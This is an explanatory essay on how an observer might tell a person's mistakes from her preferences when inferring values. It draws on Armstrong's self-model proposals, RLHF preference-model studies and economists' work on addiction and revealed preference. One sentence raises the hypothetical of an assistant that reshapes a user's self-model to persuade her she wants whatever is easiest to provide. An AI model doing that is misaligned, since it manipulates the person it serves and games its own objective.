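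A theorist who can choose the computational cost after seeing an error can explain a great many errors, much as an observer who can choose any planner can make any reward function fit the observed behavior. Resource rationality is more informative when a cost measured in one task predicts mistakes in another.

Armstrong and Mindermann see some promise in this approach, because it could indicate in advance which planners are likely, but they doubt that anyone can carry it out in practice. They also object that it wrongly treats human goals as roughly the same as evolution's. That objection applies to the version they discuss, in which a bias was optimal in some ancestral environment. It has less force against a claim about Ruth's own time and money, but to decide whether an hour of comparing keyboards was worth it, one must already know how much she values the hour and the keyboard.

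Having a good reason for an error does not make it a preference. An assistant that could compare a thousand keyboards in a second should choose the one Ruth would have chosen with unlimited time, not copy her shortcut. Random variation can also be useful. *Computation noise promotes zero-shot adaptation to uncertainty during decision-making* (Findling and Wyart, 2024) found that a moderate amount of it helped artificial neural networks adapt to uncertain conditions. Even if some inconsistency helps Ruth in the same way, it should not be counted among her values.

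### Inferring values and errors together

If biases follow known patterns, an observer can write the patterns into the planner and estimate their strength together with the reward. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman did this by using Bayesian inference to identify specific planning errors, such as looking only a short way ahead, while inferring the agent's preferences. Other researchers added errors that come from breaking a plan into sub-plans, or let players in simple economic games infer their opponents' impulsiveness and how far ahead those opponents plan.

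One error that Evans and his co-authors modelled is hyperbolic discounting, under which a reward r that arrives after d days feels worth r / (1 + kd). A bias like this can leave a trace that a simple preference would not, as an invented example shows. Suppose that a slice of party cake is worth 4 to Ruth when she eats it, that declining it brings a health benefit worth 10 after ten days, and that k is 0.2.

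1. Ten days before the party, the cake is 10 days away and feels worth 4 / 3, or about 1.3. The health benefit is 20 days away and feels worth 10 / 5 = 2. She tells the host that she will not want any cake.
2. At the party, the cake feels worth 4 and the health benefit 10 / 3, or about 3.3. She eats the cake.

Someone who discounts by the same percentage each day would never reverse her decision like this, because waiting ten days multiplies both values by the same factor. The reversal is therefore evidence about k, and once the observer has estimated k, both the plan and the lapse are evidence about how much the person values cake and health. A model that allows only noisy rationality has to treat one of the two decisions as chance.

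The inference works because the observer's model excludes other explanations. Ruth may have enjoyed telling the host that she was on a diet, or her wishes may have changed during those ten days. A model with only two rewards and one discount rate cannot represent either possibility, so no evidence can favour either one. Valuing the health benefit at 10 and treating the pull of the cake as a distortion also assumes that Ruth's values are the undiscounted ones.

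Armstrong and Mindermann mention hundreds of biases, and writing each one down by hand is slow. In 2019, Rohin Shah and his co-authors explored learning the planner from data instead. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, this relies on two assumptions. The first is that the person's planner is close to noisily rational, within a very large space of possible planners. The second is that the observer can learn the planner through supervised learning, which requires examples where the observer already knows the reward.

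Assuming that Ruth's planner is close to noisily rational rules out the interpretation that she hates everything she does. But this assumption doesn't work well when her lapses are frequent. If she eats cake against her own preferences at eight parties out of ten, her planner is not very close to noisily rational, so the assumption will tend to favor the interpretation that she wanted the cake.

Examples with a known reward are more powerful. Suppose the canteen puts a five-dollar note at the front of the counter and an identical one at the back, and Ruth takes the front one 82 per cent of the time. The notes are worth the same, so the log-odds of 1.5 must come from their position. If position has the same effect on her choice of food, then b is 1.5 and, since she takes cake on 73 per cent of days, u is −0.5, which means she prefers fruit.

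This conclusion assumes that Ruth places no value on convenience when she picks up a banknote, and that her planner is the same for money and for cake. The experiment by Lopez-Persem and colleagues gives a reason to doubt the second assumption. Their participants' head start varied with the pair of categories, in proportion to how much each person preferred one of them, so a bias measured on rock and jazz would not have carried over to two kinds of snack. Random variation between people and tasks is easy to include in such a model, but a bias that depends on the preference being measured is much harder to separate from that preference.

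### When the model of the person is wrong

A small mistake about the planner can lead to a large mistake about the reward. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues) studies a case in which people compare two short clips of a vehicle driving around a grid. The vehicle loses 1 point for each move, gains 1 for each coin and gains 50 for reaching the goal. An algorithm has to infer these point values only from which clip a person prefers.

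Researchers usually assume that people prefer the clip with the higher point total, called its *partial return*. An alternative is that people judge each clip by its *regret*, which is how far the driving fell short of the best possible driving. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite earlier research which found that regret described people's preferences better.

Two invented clips of three moves each illustrate how much this matters. Both start five moves from the goal. In one, the vehicle drives towards the goal and collects nothing. In the other, it drives directly away from the goal and picks up a coin.

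| | Towards the goal, no coin | Away from the goal, one coin |
|---|---|---|
| Points in the clip | −3 | −2 |
| Best total still possible, including the clip | 45 | 40 |
| Regret | 0 | 5 |
| Chance that a person prefers it, judging by partial return | 27% | 73% |
| Chance that a person prefers it, judging by regret | 99% | 1% |

Suppose that people judge by regret, so almost all of them prefer the drive towards the goal, but the algorithm assumes they judge by partial return. If the value of a coin is the only unknown, the observed preferences imply that the clip with the coin is 5 points worse. Since both clips have the same number of moves, the algorithm infers that a coin is worth −5, when its true value is +1. The people made no mistake, and more comparisons of the same kind would only make the algorithm more confident in the wrong value.

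In a different version of the game, tunnels carry the vehicle to a random exit, and one exit deducts 50 points and ends the game. Because chance affects the result, a person can prefer either the clip that turned out well or the one that shows the better decision. Under the regret model, people prefer the better decision, while under a third model, *change in expected return*, they prefer the better result. An algorithm that confuses good results with good decisions will treat a lucky gamble as a good choice.

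The obvious response is to find a more accurate model of how people judge. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues do the opposite and try to make people's judgements fit the model. They tested three ways of doing so:

- They showed people the partial return or the regret of each clip while they compared them.
- They trained people to apply one of the models before asking for their preferences.
- They changed only the wording of the question.

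Showing people the numbers and training them both produced judgements close to whichever model the researchers were aiming for. Showing the numbers requires already knowing the reward function, so the researchers offer it only as a proof of concept. Training can be used in practice, but in a follow-up experiment, people trained on one of the models did not conform to it at all in a new setting, possibly because they were tired. Rewording the question helped significantly only for some combinations of model and setting.

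The aim was to change how people express their preferences without changing the reward function. Researchers can check the learned reward against the true one in a game with fixed points, but not for Ruth's evening at a party. If she learns to rate evenings by how far she fell short of her best choices, her answers will be easier for an algorithm to interpret, but they may reflect her instructor's idea of a good choice as well as her own. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite evidence that people sometimes override their own judgements when they believe their answers will shape an AI system, and conclude that such answers reflect both what people want and the interface that collects them.

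## Using people's own judgements of their mistakes

Ruth has opinions about which of her choices were mistakes. She may tell a friend that she always eats too much at parties, or laugh at herself for offering $45 for a keyboard because she had just written down the number 90. Such remarks come from her *self-model*, the internal representation that an agent has of its own behaviour, values and errors. Armstrong's second proposal, in the part of *Beyond algorithmic equivalence* about self-modelling, is to define an agent's reward function as the one that its self-model ascribes to it.

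### Predicting one's own price

Armstrong returns to the person in his anchoring example, but now she can also plan ahead, for which she has to predict what she will do later. With the figures used earlier, his first case goes like this:

1. Today Ruth thinks about tomorrow's keyboard sale and predicts her own price. Her prediction depends on the keyboard and leaves the random number out. She expects to offer $30.
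2. Tomorrow she writes down 90 and offers $45.

Her self-model's forecast is wrong by $15, but Armstrong suggests that it may still be the correct model of her values. If so, the keyboard is worth $30 to her and the other $15 is error.

This would also settle which baseline to use, which the wiring diagram could not do. But the answer depends on how Ruth made her prediction. If she asked herself what the keyboard is worth to her, she would say $30. If she averaged her past offers for similar keyboards, she would say about $35, so her self-model can reflect the number's influence even if it leaves out the number itself.

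A more basic problem is that Ruth may leave the number out either because she doesn't regard it as part of what she wants or because she has never noticed its effect. People fail to notice preferences as well as errors. Suppose she always takes the window seat in a café because daylight cheers her up, but doesn't realise that this is why. Her self-model would leave out the daylight too, so a real preference would count as an error on Armstrong's definition.

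### Hiding the number from oneself

In the second case, the agent can also choose, before the number appears, to hide it from her future self. She is only sometimes aware of the number's effect. Armstrong supposes that she hides the number whenever she is aware of the effect, and never otherwise.

This is stronger evidence that anchoring is an error, because Ruth now knows about the influence and acts against it. If she just disliked numbered cards, she would also hide them when she was unaware of the influence. She also doesn't behave like someone who enjoys naming numbers she has just heard, since a person who learns that she likes chocolate with nuts doesn't usually start hiding the nuts from herself. One can still invent a reward function that fits her behaviour, such as one that rewards looking unbiased in front of a friend, but it has to include a new motive that appears only when she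 understands the effect.

The reverse inference is much weaker. If Ruth knows about the effect and leaves the card uncovered, she may approve of the influence, or covering the card may be more trouble than a few dollars are worth.

Armstrong considers both cases stronger than his wiring diagrams, and says their justification is philosophical rather than ad hoc. In the diagrams, the number counted as an error because an observer thought it irrelevant to the job of a particular module. In these cases, the standard comes from the agent's own model of which parts of her behaviour are values and which are biases. Somebody still has to find that model and decide to trust it, and the decision to trust it is a normative assumption. Armstrong left it to later posts to discuss how to access self-models and what to do about their errors and contradictions.

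In the second case, though, an observer may not need to find the self-model. Hiding a card is visible behaviour, and an experimenter can control who is aware of anchoring by explaining it to only some people.

### Fragments of a model

In *Figuring out what Alice wants, part I*, Armstrong observes that people usually make brief judgements, such as "he's being silly", which they soon dismiss, and seldom consult a complete model of themselves. He calls these judgements *model fragments*. Some concern rewards ("I want cake now") and some concern rationality ("I'm hopeless around cake"). Others rank one action or outcome above another, or express surprise at what somebody did. People apply them to each other as well as to themselves, and can judge one person's action from another person's point of view.

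Armstrong thinks that many of his earlier normative assumptions, such as trusting what people say about their values or how they classify their emotions, are ways of reaching these fragments. The fragments are useful partly because people's judgements often agree. His later concept of a proto-preference, a partial model with some outcomes marked as better, is a more specific version of such a fragment.

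Armstrong describes three ways an observer could reach the fragments: access the internal model directly, look for regret and surprise, or trust certain statements made in certain circumstances. Direct access requires looking inside the person, because two people could behave identically while using different models. The other two methods need only behaviour, once somebody has defined which behaviour counts as regret and when people tell the truth. But Armstrong admits that we will probably use introspection and our own models of people to write those definitions. For example, we expect more honesty from a sober, relaxed person confiding in a computer than from a worker with an insecure job speaking on stage to the whole office.

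Regret here means the emotion, not the shortfall in reward also called regret. Armstrong finds it particularly useful because it indicates a gap between what a person's model led her to expect and what happened, much like the prediction error in reinforcement learning. Suppose Ruth wishes the next morning that she had declined the party cake, but is content to have left the shop without any. If we assume that she regrets all of her mistakes and nothing else, then eating the cake was a mistake and leaving the shop without cake was not. Of the five planner-reward pairs that fitted her behaviour at the beginning, only the endorsed one is consistent with both judgements. Her regret is also behaviour, so this conclusion depends mostly on the assumption about what regret means.

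That assumption is doubtful in several ways. In *Normative assumptions*, Armstrong acknowledges that he had conflated feeling regret with expressing it. Ruth can feel regret without mentioning it, or apologise to her host without feeling any. An observer can hear an expression of regret, but may need internal evidence to detect the feeling. By her fifth party, Ruth may predict her lapse perfectly, so that it no longer surprises her, and still regret it. Somebody who makes a sensible bet and loses may be disappointed without having made a mistake.

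### Savage changes his mind

Economists have long argued about whether people would disown certain choices if they understood them better. The argument began at a conference in Paris in May 1952, where Leonard Savage presented his theory of rational choice. Over lunch, Maurice Allais asked him to choose between Gambles 1 and 2, and then between Gambles 3 and 4. The table shows Savage's version of the gambles as a draw from 100 numbered tickets.

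| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | Nothing | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | Nothing |
| Gamble 4 | Nothing | $2,500,000 | Nothing |

Savage preferred Gamble 1 to Gamble 2, and Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. Within each pair, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever gamble one chooses, so by Savage's own *sure-thing principle* they should not affect the choice. Without those tickets, the two choices are identical, so anyone who prefers Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 should also prefer Gamble 3 to Gamble 4.

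Allais had described the gambles by their overall probabilities. When Savage later thought about them as a table of tickets, he preferred Gamble 3 and concluded that he had corrected an error, although he still felt an intuitive attraction to Gamble 4. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020), in *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, look for this error and find no sign that Savage had misread the gambles, reasoned badly or acted against his better judgement at lunch. He had looked at the same gambles in two ways, and he approved of the preference he formed in the second.

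Savage gave a simpler example. A man buying a car for $2,134.56 is tempted to add a radio for $93.85, because the extra cost seems trivial. But he reflects that if he already owned the car, he would never spend that much on a radio. Savage regards the temptation as the error, but as Dietrich and colleagues point out, he doesn't explain why one comparison is right and the other wrong. The man may be careless with money when he buys a car or stingy when he buys a radio. A reward function taken from his self-model would depend on which comparison he had in mind at the time.

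Other people do not necessarily agree with Savage. Slovic and Tversky tested this in 1974 with 29 people. Of these, 59 per cent made the same pair of choices as Savage had at lunch. They then read Savage's argument, attributed to a fictional Dr S, while the others read a case for Allais's position by a fictional Dr A. Most people in both groups kept their original choices, and Dr A was slightly more persuasive. The sample was too small to be conclusive, and no money was at stake. But Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) report in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* that more recent experiments with real payments also found that people often keep to such choices.

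### Rules that people endorse and then break

An argument from an expert may put pressure on people to agree, or provoke them to resist. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, instead confronted people with conflicts between their own decisions. They define a mistake as a violation of a rule that a person would not maintain once she understood the full implications of the rule and of her choices. This makes her own judgement the standard, much as Armstrong does. Their 110 subjects, mostly students at Ohio State University, went through three stages:

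1. They saw rules for choosing between lotteries, illustrated with coloured circles, and decided whether each rule should make choices for them or whether they would rather choose for themselves.
2. They made 33 choices between lotteries of a kind that had led people in earlier experiments to break the rules.
3. They saw each conflict between a rule they had endorsed and the lotteries they had chosen. They could change their lottery choices, drop the rule, do both or leave everything as it was.

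Any of these decisions could determine what a subject was paid. To check that people were not just agreeing with whatever they saw, Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the opposite of each rule. On average, about 85 per cent of subjects endorsed a sensible rule and about 10 per cent endorsed its opposite. But people who had endorsed a rule were no better at following it. They broke it 30 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for the rest, a difference that could be due to chance.

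The table shows how people resolved the conflicts. The percentages leave out a few cases in which they changed both the rule and the lotteries, or changed the lotteries but still broke the rule.

| Rule | What it requires | Conflicts | Changed lotteries to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant alternatives | If you choose A from A, B and C, choose A from A and B | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
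| Transitivity | If you choose A over B and B over C, choose A over C | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Consistency | If you choose A over B once, always do so | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Branch independence | Ignore any part that both lotteries share | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Independence | Keep your choice when both options are mixed with the same third lottery | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Dominance | Choose the lottery that gives the better chance of exceeding any given amount | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
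| All six rules | | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| Opposites of the six rules | | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% |

People sided with the sensible rules far more often than with their opposites. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many violations are mistakes by people's own standards, though they do not claim this of violations in general. They also suggest that some people left conflicts unresolved because they were tired. In a version of the experiment with more conflicts to resolve, people left 33 per cent of the first ones unresolved and 65 per cent of the last.

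An online follow-up with 500 people gave less favourable results. It tested only the independence rule and its opposite, and people changed their lottery choices to fit the rule in 31 per cent of conflicts, whichever of the two rules was involved. Some may simply have been obeying the rule they had ticked. People with below-average scores on a test of careful reasoning changed their lottery choices more often than they dropped the independence rule (36 against 17 per cent), while people with above-average scores did the two about equally often. If revisions came from deeper reflection, one would expect the better reasoners to side with the rule more often.

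Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the laboratory data one rule at a time. They found robust evidence that people treat violations as mistakes for only two of the six rules, irrelevant alternatives and transitivity. The high figure for consistency is hard to interpret because the data contain only seven conflicts with its opposite for comparison. Their own online experiment with 451 people confirmed the result for irrelevant alternatives, though with smaller effects. They suggest that people may not recognise that they have broken the more complicated rules, even after somebody points it out.

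Herweg and colleagues thought that the original design favoured the rules. Presenting sensible rules next to absurd ones may make the sensible ones look better, and only people who had endorsed a rule and then broken it got a chance to revise. They removed the opposites and let everybody reconsider every choice. They also displayed some lotteries so that people could see a reason for breaking a rule, as in this pair:

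| | 18% chance | 20% chance | 42% chance | 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery A | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Lottery B | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both lotteries have a 20 per cent chance of paying €30, but A has a 42 per cent chance of paying €9 and B only 38 per cent. The dominance rule therefore requires choosing A. Yet if the last column comes up, someone who chose A gets nothing and knows that she could have had €30. She might choose B to avoid that regret. In an earlier experiment with the same lotteries at a third of the stakes, 42 per cent of people chose the equivalent of B. If people choose B for this reason, avoiding regret is one of the things they want, and regret is not only a sign that something went wrong.

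Herweg and colleagues counted a violation as a mistake if the person changed her lotteries to fit the rule and finally endorsed it, and as intentional if she kept breaking the rule and finally rejected it. About 70 per cent of the violations they could classify were intentional. They could also classify about half of their subjects. Of these, 24 per cent never broke a rule, 24 per cent broke rules only by mistake, and 52 per cent broke at least one on purpose. Intentional violations clearly outnumbered mistakes for three of the four rules, but not for dominance.

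People have opinions about which of their choices were mistakes, and for some simple rules those opinions seem fairly robust. For more complicated rules, their opinions depend on how the experimenter explains the rule and which reasons the display shows. An observer who tried to infer Ruth's errors from her self-model would face the same difficulty, because asking her about that model may change it.

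### Paying for restraint

Outside the laboratory, some people do something very similar to hiding the number when they use *commitment devices*, arrangements that restrict their own later choices. Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006) offered clients of a bank in the Philippines an account that locked up their savings until they reached a date or an amount they had chosen. The account paid no extra interest, but 28 per cent of those offered it opened one. Someone who expected to agree with all her future decisions would have little reason to do so.

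The other 72 per cent may have had no problem with saving, or may have had one without knowing it. People also don't always take up a commitment device out of considered judgement. Carrera and colleagues (2022) offered commitment contracts to gym members in an experiment with 1,248 people. About half of those who accepted a contract to go to the gym more often also accepted one to go less often. Hardly anyone can have believed they exercised both too little and too much, so confusion or a wish to please the researchers probably explains part of the take-up. A single act of self-restraint is therefore weaker evidence than Armstrong's example suggests, in which an imaginary agent hides the number every time she is aware of its effect.

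### What people get wrong about themselves

Self-models can be badly mistaken. In a 2002 study, Pronin, Lin and Ross described several common biases to people, who tended to rate themselves as less susceptible than the average American, a tendency psychologists call the *bias blind spot*. This suggests that Armstrong's first case, in which the agent leaves the anchor out of her self-model, is common in real life, but that people usually leave a bias out because they are unaware of it.

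People can also be wrong about what they have just chosen. In 2005, Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. In some trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked them to explain their choice. Participants detected at most about a quarter of these swaps, and some justified their choice with details that only the rejected face had. This effect, called *choice blindness*, weakens the evidence from people who defend their choices after hearing an argument against them, because some would have defended the opposite choice just as readily, though others may be expressing a considered preference.

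Self-models still have some use despite these findings. Choosing between two strangers' faces matters little, and people probably know more about wants that have shaped their lives for years. Ruth could hardly be tricked into believing she has never been on a diet, but her explanation of why she ate a particular slice of cake may be a guess, much like one a friend would make.

### Drives that people disown

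Even an accurate self-model may change. A reader of Armstrong's post described a philosopher who uses heroin and keeps changing his mind about whether it satisfies his full preferences. His experience of the drug stays the same, but introspection, a new argument or a brain scan may alter his opinion of it, and he may never know when he has finished updating. The reader suggested using the opinion the philosopher would settle on after long thought, but noted that the philosopher might never reach one, and that there may be no fact about whether some drives are values or biases. Armstrong agreed that the matter is indeterminate in principle, but thought "we can make some good judgements in practice".

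He also linked the problem to learning processes that the learner can rig or influence. If an assistant takes Ruth's reward function from her self-model and can also change that self-model, it could persuade her that she wants whatever is easiest to provide.

Self-models can also contradict themselves at a single time. For example, some subjects saw that their choices conflicted with a rule but kept both the choices and the rule. Armstrong accepts that model fragments are often contradictory but leaves the problem for later. Until somebody solves it, his definition may give one person several reward functions.

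In 1971, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt offered a way of choosing between conflicting drives. A *first-order* desire is a desire to do or have something, and a *higher-order* desire is about one's own desires. Frankfurt's unwilling addict wants both to take the drug and to abstain, but he wants to be moved by the desire to abstain. On Frankfurt's account, he identifies with that desire, and the craving moves him against his will. Savage's approval of his second preference has a similar structure, and Dietrich and colleagues suggest representing it as a second-order attitude.

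Frankfurt asks a slightly different question from Armstrong. An addict may correctly believe that he wants heroin and wish that he didn't. Under Armstrong's definition, heroin belongs in his reward function if his self-model only lists his desires. The definition excludes heroin only if the self-model also classes the craving as a bias, which is close to what Frankfurt means by failing to identify with a desire.

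Shame is a difficult case for both of them. A man who grew up believing that attraction to other men is a disease may avoid the men he finds attractive precisely when he notices the attraction. He behaves like the agent who hides the number whenever she is aware of its effect, so the same reasoning would class his attraction as an error. A private conversation with a computer would remove his fear of other people's reactions but not his own disapproval, and direct access to his self-model would only confirm that the disapproval is sincere. Other model fragments might count against it, such as his happiness in the company of a man he likes or his regret in old age about how he lived, but an observer would then have to decide which fragments to believe.

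We could ask whether the man wants to have his higher-order desire, but his answer would express another desire, about which we could ask the same question. This is the regress problem for Frankfurt's account. Frankfurt replied that the series stops when a person commits himself decisively to one of his desires. Gary Watson objected in 1975 that higher-order desires are still only desires, and that stopping at one is arbitrary unless something gives it special authority. The man who is ashamed of his attraction may have committed himself to his higher-order desire as decisively as anyone could.

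## How economists separate mistakes from preferences

Governments tax cigarettes, pay for drug rehabilitation and encourage workers to save for retirement, partly because they think people make mistakes in these areas. To judge whether such a policy helps, an economist needs to know what those people want. The traditional method is *revealed preference*, which ranks whatever a person chose above everything she could have chosen instead. If her choices are consistent, a policy makes her better off when it gives her something higher in that ranking.

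The method fails when choices conflict, as Ruth's do if she takes cake when it is at the front of the canteen counter and fruit when fruit is at the front. The economists B. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel have proposed two remedies, one that relies heavily on neuroscience and another that uses as little psychology as possible.

### Addiction as a switch between two modes

Addicts are a hard case for revealed preference. Bernheim and Rangel (2002), in *Addiction and Cue-Conditioned Cognitive Processes*, report that 70 per cent of smokers in 2000 wanted to quit completely and 41 per cent stopped for at least a day, but only 4.7 per cent lasted more than three months. Some addicts call their drug use a mistake even while taking the drug. Yet addicts also respond to prices, and cut down when they expect prices to rise, so at least some of their drug use is deliberate.

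Bernheim and Rangel (2004), in *Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes*, account for both patterns with a model in which a person switches between two modes:

1. In the "cold" mode, he considers all his options and their consequences, including the risk of losing control later, and picks the one he prefers.
2. A cue that he associates with past use, such as a familiar bar, may switch him into the "hot" mode. The risk depends on how much he has used the drug before and on the way of life he has chosen.
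3. In the hot mode, he takes the drug whatever he prefers.
4. Taking the drug tends to make him more sensitive to cues, while abstaining tends to make him less so.

To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a recovering alcoholic values an evening at a bar at 10 and an evening at home at 6, and a drinking bout takes away 15. If the risk of entering the hot mode is 40 per cent at the bar and 5 per cent at home, the bar is worth 4 on average and home 5.25, so he stays at home. After a long abstinence, the risks might fall to 10 and 1 per cent. The bar is then worth 8.5 and home 5.85, so he goes out, even though his tastes have not changed.

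In the terms used for Ruth, the man's reward function is whatever he pursues in the cold mode, and the hot mode is part of his planner. In the hot mode, the planner produces the same action for every reward function, as in the indifferent pair. His drinking in that mode is therefore no evidence of what he wants, although his decision to stay at home is. He may also drink for pleasure in the cold mode, so the model doesn't treat all drug use as a mistake.

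The distinction matters for policy because a tax on the drug does not discourage anyone in the hot mode, but it leaves addicts with less money for everything else. Bernheim and Rangel conclude that such taxes can do harm even when people take too much of a drug, and that a subsidy is sometimes better. They also see a role for removing cues, for example by restricting advertising.

### The evidence for a malfunction

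An economist who uses the model still needs a reason to call the hot mode a fault rather than a strong desire. Bernheim and Rangel (2005), in *From neuroscience to public policy*, look for that reason in the brain's dopamine system, which they describe as a mechanism for forecasting pleasure. When monkeys learn that a reward follows a cue, their dopamine response moves from the reward to the cue, and its size matches the expected reward. If the experimenter then increases the reward, the system responds to the cue as before and responds again when the reward arrives, by an amount that matches the increase.

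The experiments on wanting and liking showed that, in animals, the forecast is distinct from the pleasure itself. In people, dopamine-blocking drugs did not reduce the pleasure that amphetamine and nicotine users reported. But the forecast strongly affects behaviour. In experiments that began in 1954, rats that could stimulate their own dopamine system by pressing a lever did so 5,000 to 10,000 times an hour. They ignored food, water and mates, and endured painful shocks to reach the lever.

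With ordinary food, the forecast stops rising once it matches the pleasure. Addictive drugs also trigger dopamine directly, so the brain receives a signal that the drug was better than expected even when it wasn't. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a drug gives a pleasure of 10 and adds 20 to the error signal each time. The error is zero only when 10 + 20 − forecast = 0, so the forecast settles at 30, three times the pleasure. Bernheim and Rangel argue that a person can resist this exaggerated forecast with deliberate effort but can't consciously correct it.

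This is better evidence of an error than the strength of a craving, because it compares a forecast with the outcome it is supposed to predict. But the argument assumes that the system's function is to predict pleasure. If its function were to set how hard to pursue something, a high signal for heroin might not be a malfunction. The chemistry alone also doesn't determine who becomes an addict, since only about 15 or 16 per cent of people become addicted within ten years of first trying cocaine. And the argument doesn't obviously apply to Ruth's cake, because scientists still disagreed about whether fats and sugars could be addictive, and the forecast should be roughly right for ordinary food.

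### A ranking that never overrules a choice

Few mistakes have such a well-studied mechanism. In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2008), which appeared in a journal the following year, Bernheim and Rangel therefore propose a method that works for any pattern of choices, whatever produces it. They describe a choice situation as a pair (X, d). X is the set of available options, and d is an *ancillary condition*, a feature of the situation that may affect the choice but that the economist considers irrelevant to the person's welfare. C(X, d) is the set of options that the person is willing to choose there. The ranking P* is then:

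x P* y if and only if y is not in C(X, d) for any situation (X, d) in which both x and y are available.

An option x ranks above y if the person never chooses y when she could have x. Suppose Ruth's canteen sometimes offers sandwiches too, and has two layouts. Layout A puts any cake at the front, and layout B puts any fruit there.

| Layout | Cake or fruit | Cake or sandwich | Fruit or sandwich | All three |
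|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Cake | Cake | Fruit | Cake |
| B | Fruit | Cake | Fruit | Fruit |

Ruth never takes the sandwich when she could have cake or fruit, so both rank above it. But she takes cake over fruit in one layout and fruit over cake in the other, so P* ranks neither above the other.

Now suppose that a tall cake stand hides the fruit in layout A, and that Ruth, when asked at the till, doesn't know there was any. An economist could discard the two choices in that layout where both cake and fruit were on offer. In the remaining choices she never takes cake when fruit is available, so the economist would rank fruit above cake. If the fruit bowl had hidden the cake in layout B, discarding the corresponding choices would put cake above fruit.

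P* has two useful properties. First, it cannot contain a cycle. If it ranked a above b, b above c, and c above a, then Ruth could choose none of them when she was offered all three, but she has to choose something. Second, it is the most detailed ranking that never makes any of her choices a mistake. If P* leaves cake and fruit unranked, Ruth sometimes takes fruit when cake is available, so a ranking that put cake above fruit would make that choice a mistake.

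Because of this caution, P* often does not settle which option is better. Under Armstrong's anchoring formula, Ruth offers between $22.50 and $47.25 for the keyboard, depending on the number she has just written down. P* implies that she should buy it for less than $22.50 and refuse it for more than $47.25. It gives no recommendation between those prices, even at $40, where all three earlier methods for removing the anchor's influence imply that she should not buy.

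Economists also have to decide what goes into d. If every feature of a situation counted as part of the option, "cake at the front" and "cake at the back" would be different options, and Ruth's choices would never conflict, but they would be useless as a guide to any new situation. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking whether a feature belongs to the experience or to the act of choosing. A car's colour stays the same if an official chooses the car on someone's behalf, so colour is part of the option. The time at which the person chose does not carry over to the official's choice, so they treat it as an ancillary condition. They consider this distinction natural but allow other economists to draw it differently.

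### Which choices to discard

Bernheim and Rangel allow evidence other than choices mainly to show that a person misunderstood what she was choosing between. She may have overlooked some options, forgotten a relevant fact, forecast the consequences wrongly or failed to learn from experience. They define a *mistake* as a choice made under such a misunderstanding that contradicts her choices in situations without one.

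Bernheim and Rangel give the example of a man who picks x when he hears a description of the options and y when part of the description is in writing. We would disregard the second choice if we learned that the room was dark, that an eye doctor had certified him blind, or that a brain scan had shown damage to his visual system, because each fact suggests that he never took in the written information. Simpler evidence may be enough, such as a short test of what he knew or his own statement that he had misread something. Bernheim and Rangel would also discard the choices of American visitors to Britain who look left and step in front of a car coming from the right.

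These economists use the evidence to exclude a choice, but not to replace it with a measure of happiness. If nearly all of a person's choices are suspect, as with severe dementia, they would instead use the choices of similar people whose decision-making is sound.

Addiction meets their test because, on their account, the brain has processed information about the drug badly. Ruth's choice to eat cake at the party probably doesn't meet it, since she sees the cake, knows what is in it and remembers her diet. Ten days earlier she had told the host that she wouldn't want any, so her two choices conflict, but neither rests on an obvious misunderstanding. Bernheim and Rangel discuss this kind of reversal and give an argument for each choice. The earlier one was free of temptation, but she may be able to appreciate cake properly only when it is in front of her.

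Asking Ruth which of the two choices should count doesn't settle the question, because she would have to answer either before the party or at it, and so from one of the two points of view in dispute. Bernheim and Rangel consider other rules, such as following the choice she makes most often. They object that counting situations is arbitrary, because one can multiply them at will, and that she may think most clearly in a rare one.

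### Adding a theory of how people choose

Other economists accept stronger assumptions in return for more definite answers. Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin hold that choices alone cannot identify preferences, which agrees with Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes Kőszegi and Rabin's method, which assumes that people prefer more money to less in every circumstance and prefer a higher chance of a better outcome, so that their bets reveal their beliefs. If those beliefs differ from the actual frequencies, the person has made a "revealed mistake", and the economist works out what she would have chosen with correct beliefs.

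Suppose Ruth would pay up to $25 for a warranty that replaces a $100 keyboard if it breaks. She may dislike risk, or she may think that keyboards often break. To find out, we could let her choose between $10 if the keyboard breaks and $10 if someone draws a red ball from a bag of 100 balls. If she is indifferent when the bag contains 25 red balls, she seems to think the keyboard has a 25 per cent chance of breaking. That belief fully explains her price, without any dislike of risk. If only 5 per cent of keyboards break, she would have paid up to about $5 had she known, so buying the warranty for $20 is a mistake.

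This approach separates error from preference clearly because we can check the belief against a fact. We still have to assume that $10 is worth the same to her whether or not she has a broken keyboard to replace. The approach also doesn't help with the party cake, where Ruth may have no false belief.

Ariel Rubinstein and Yuval Salant start from the choice procedure. They describe a choice as a pair (A, f), where A is the set of options and f is a "frame", such as the order in which a shop lists its goods. They assume that the frame doesn't change a person's underlying preferences but triggers a rule of thumb, which combines with those preferences to produce the choice. If Ruth scrolls down a list of ten keyboards and buys the third because it is the first that is good enough, we can infer that she prefers it to the first two, but not how she ranks it against the other seven, which she never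 looked at. Ordinary revealed preference would rank it above all nine others.

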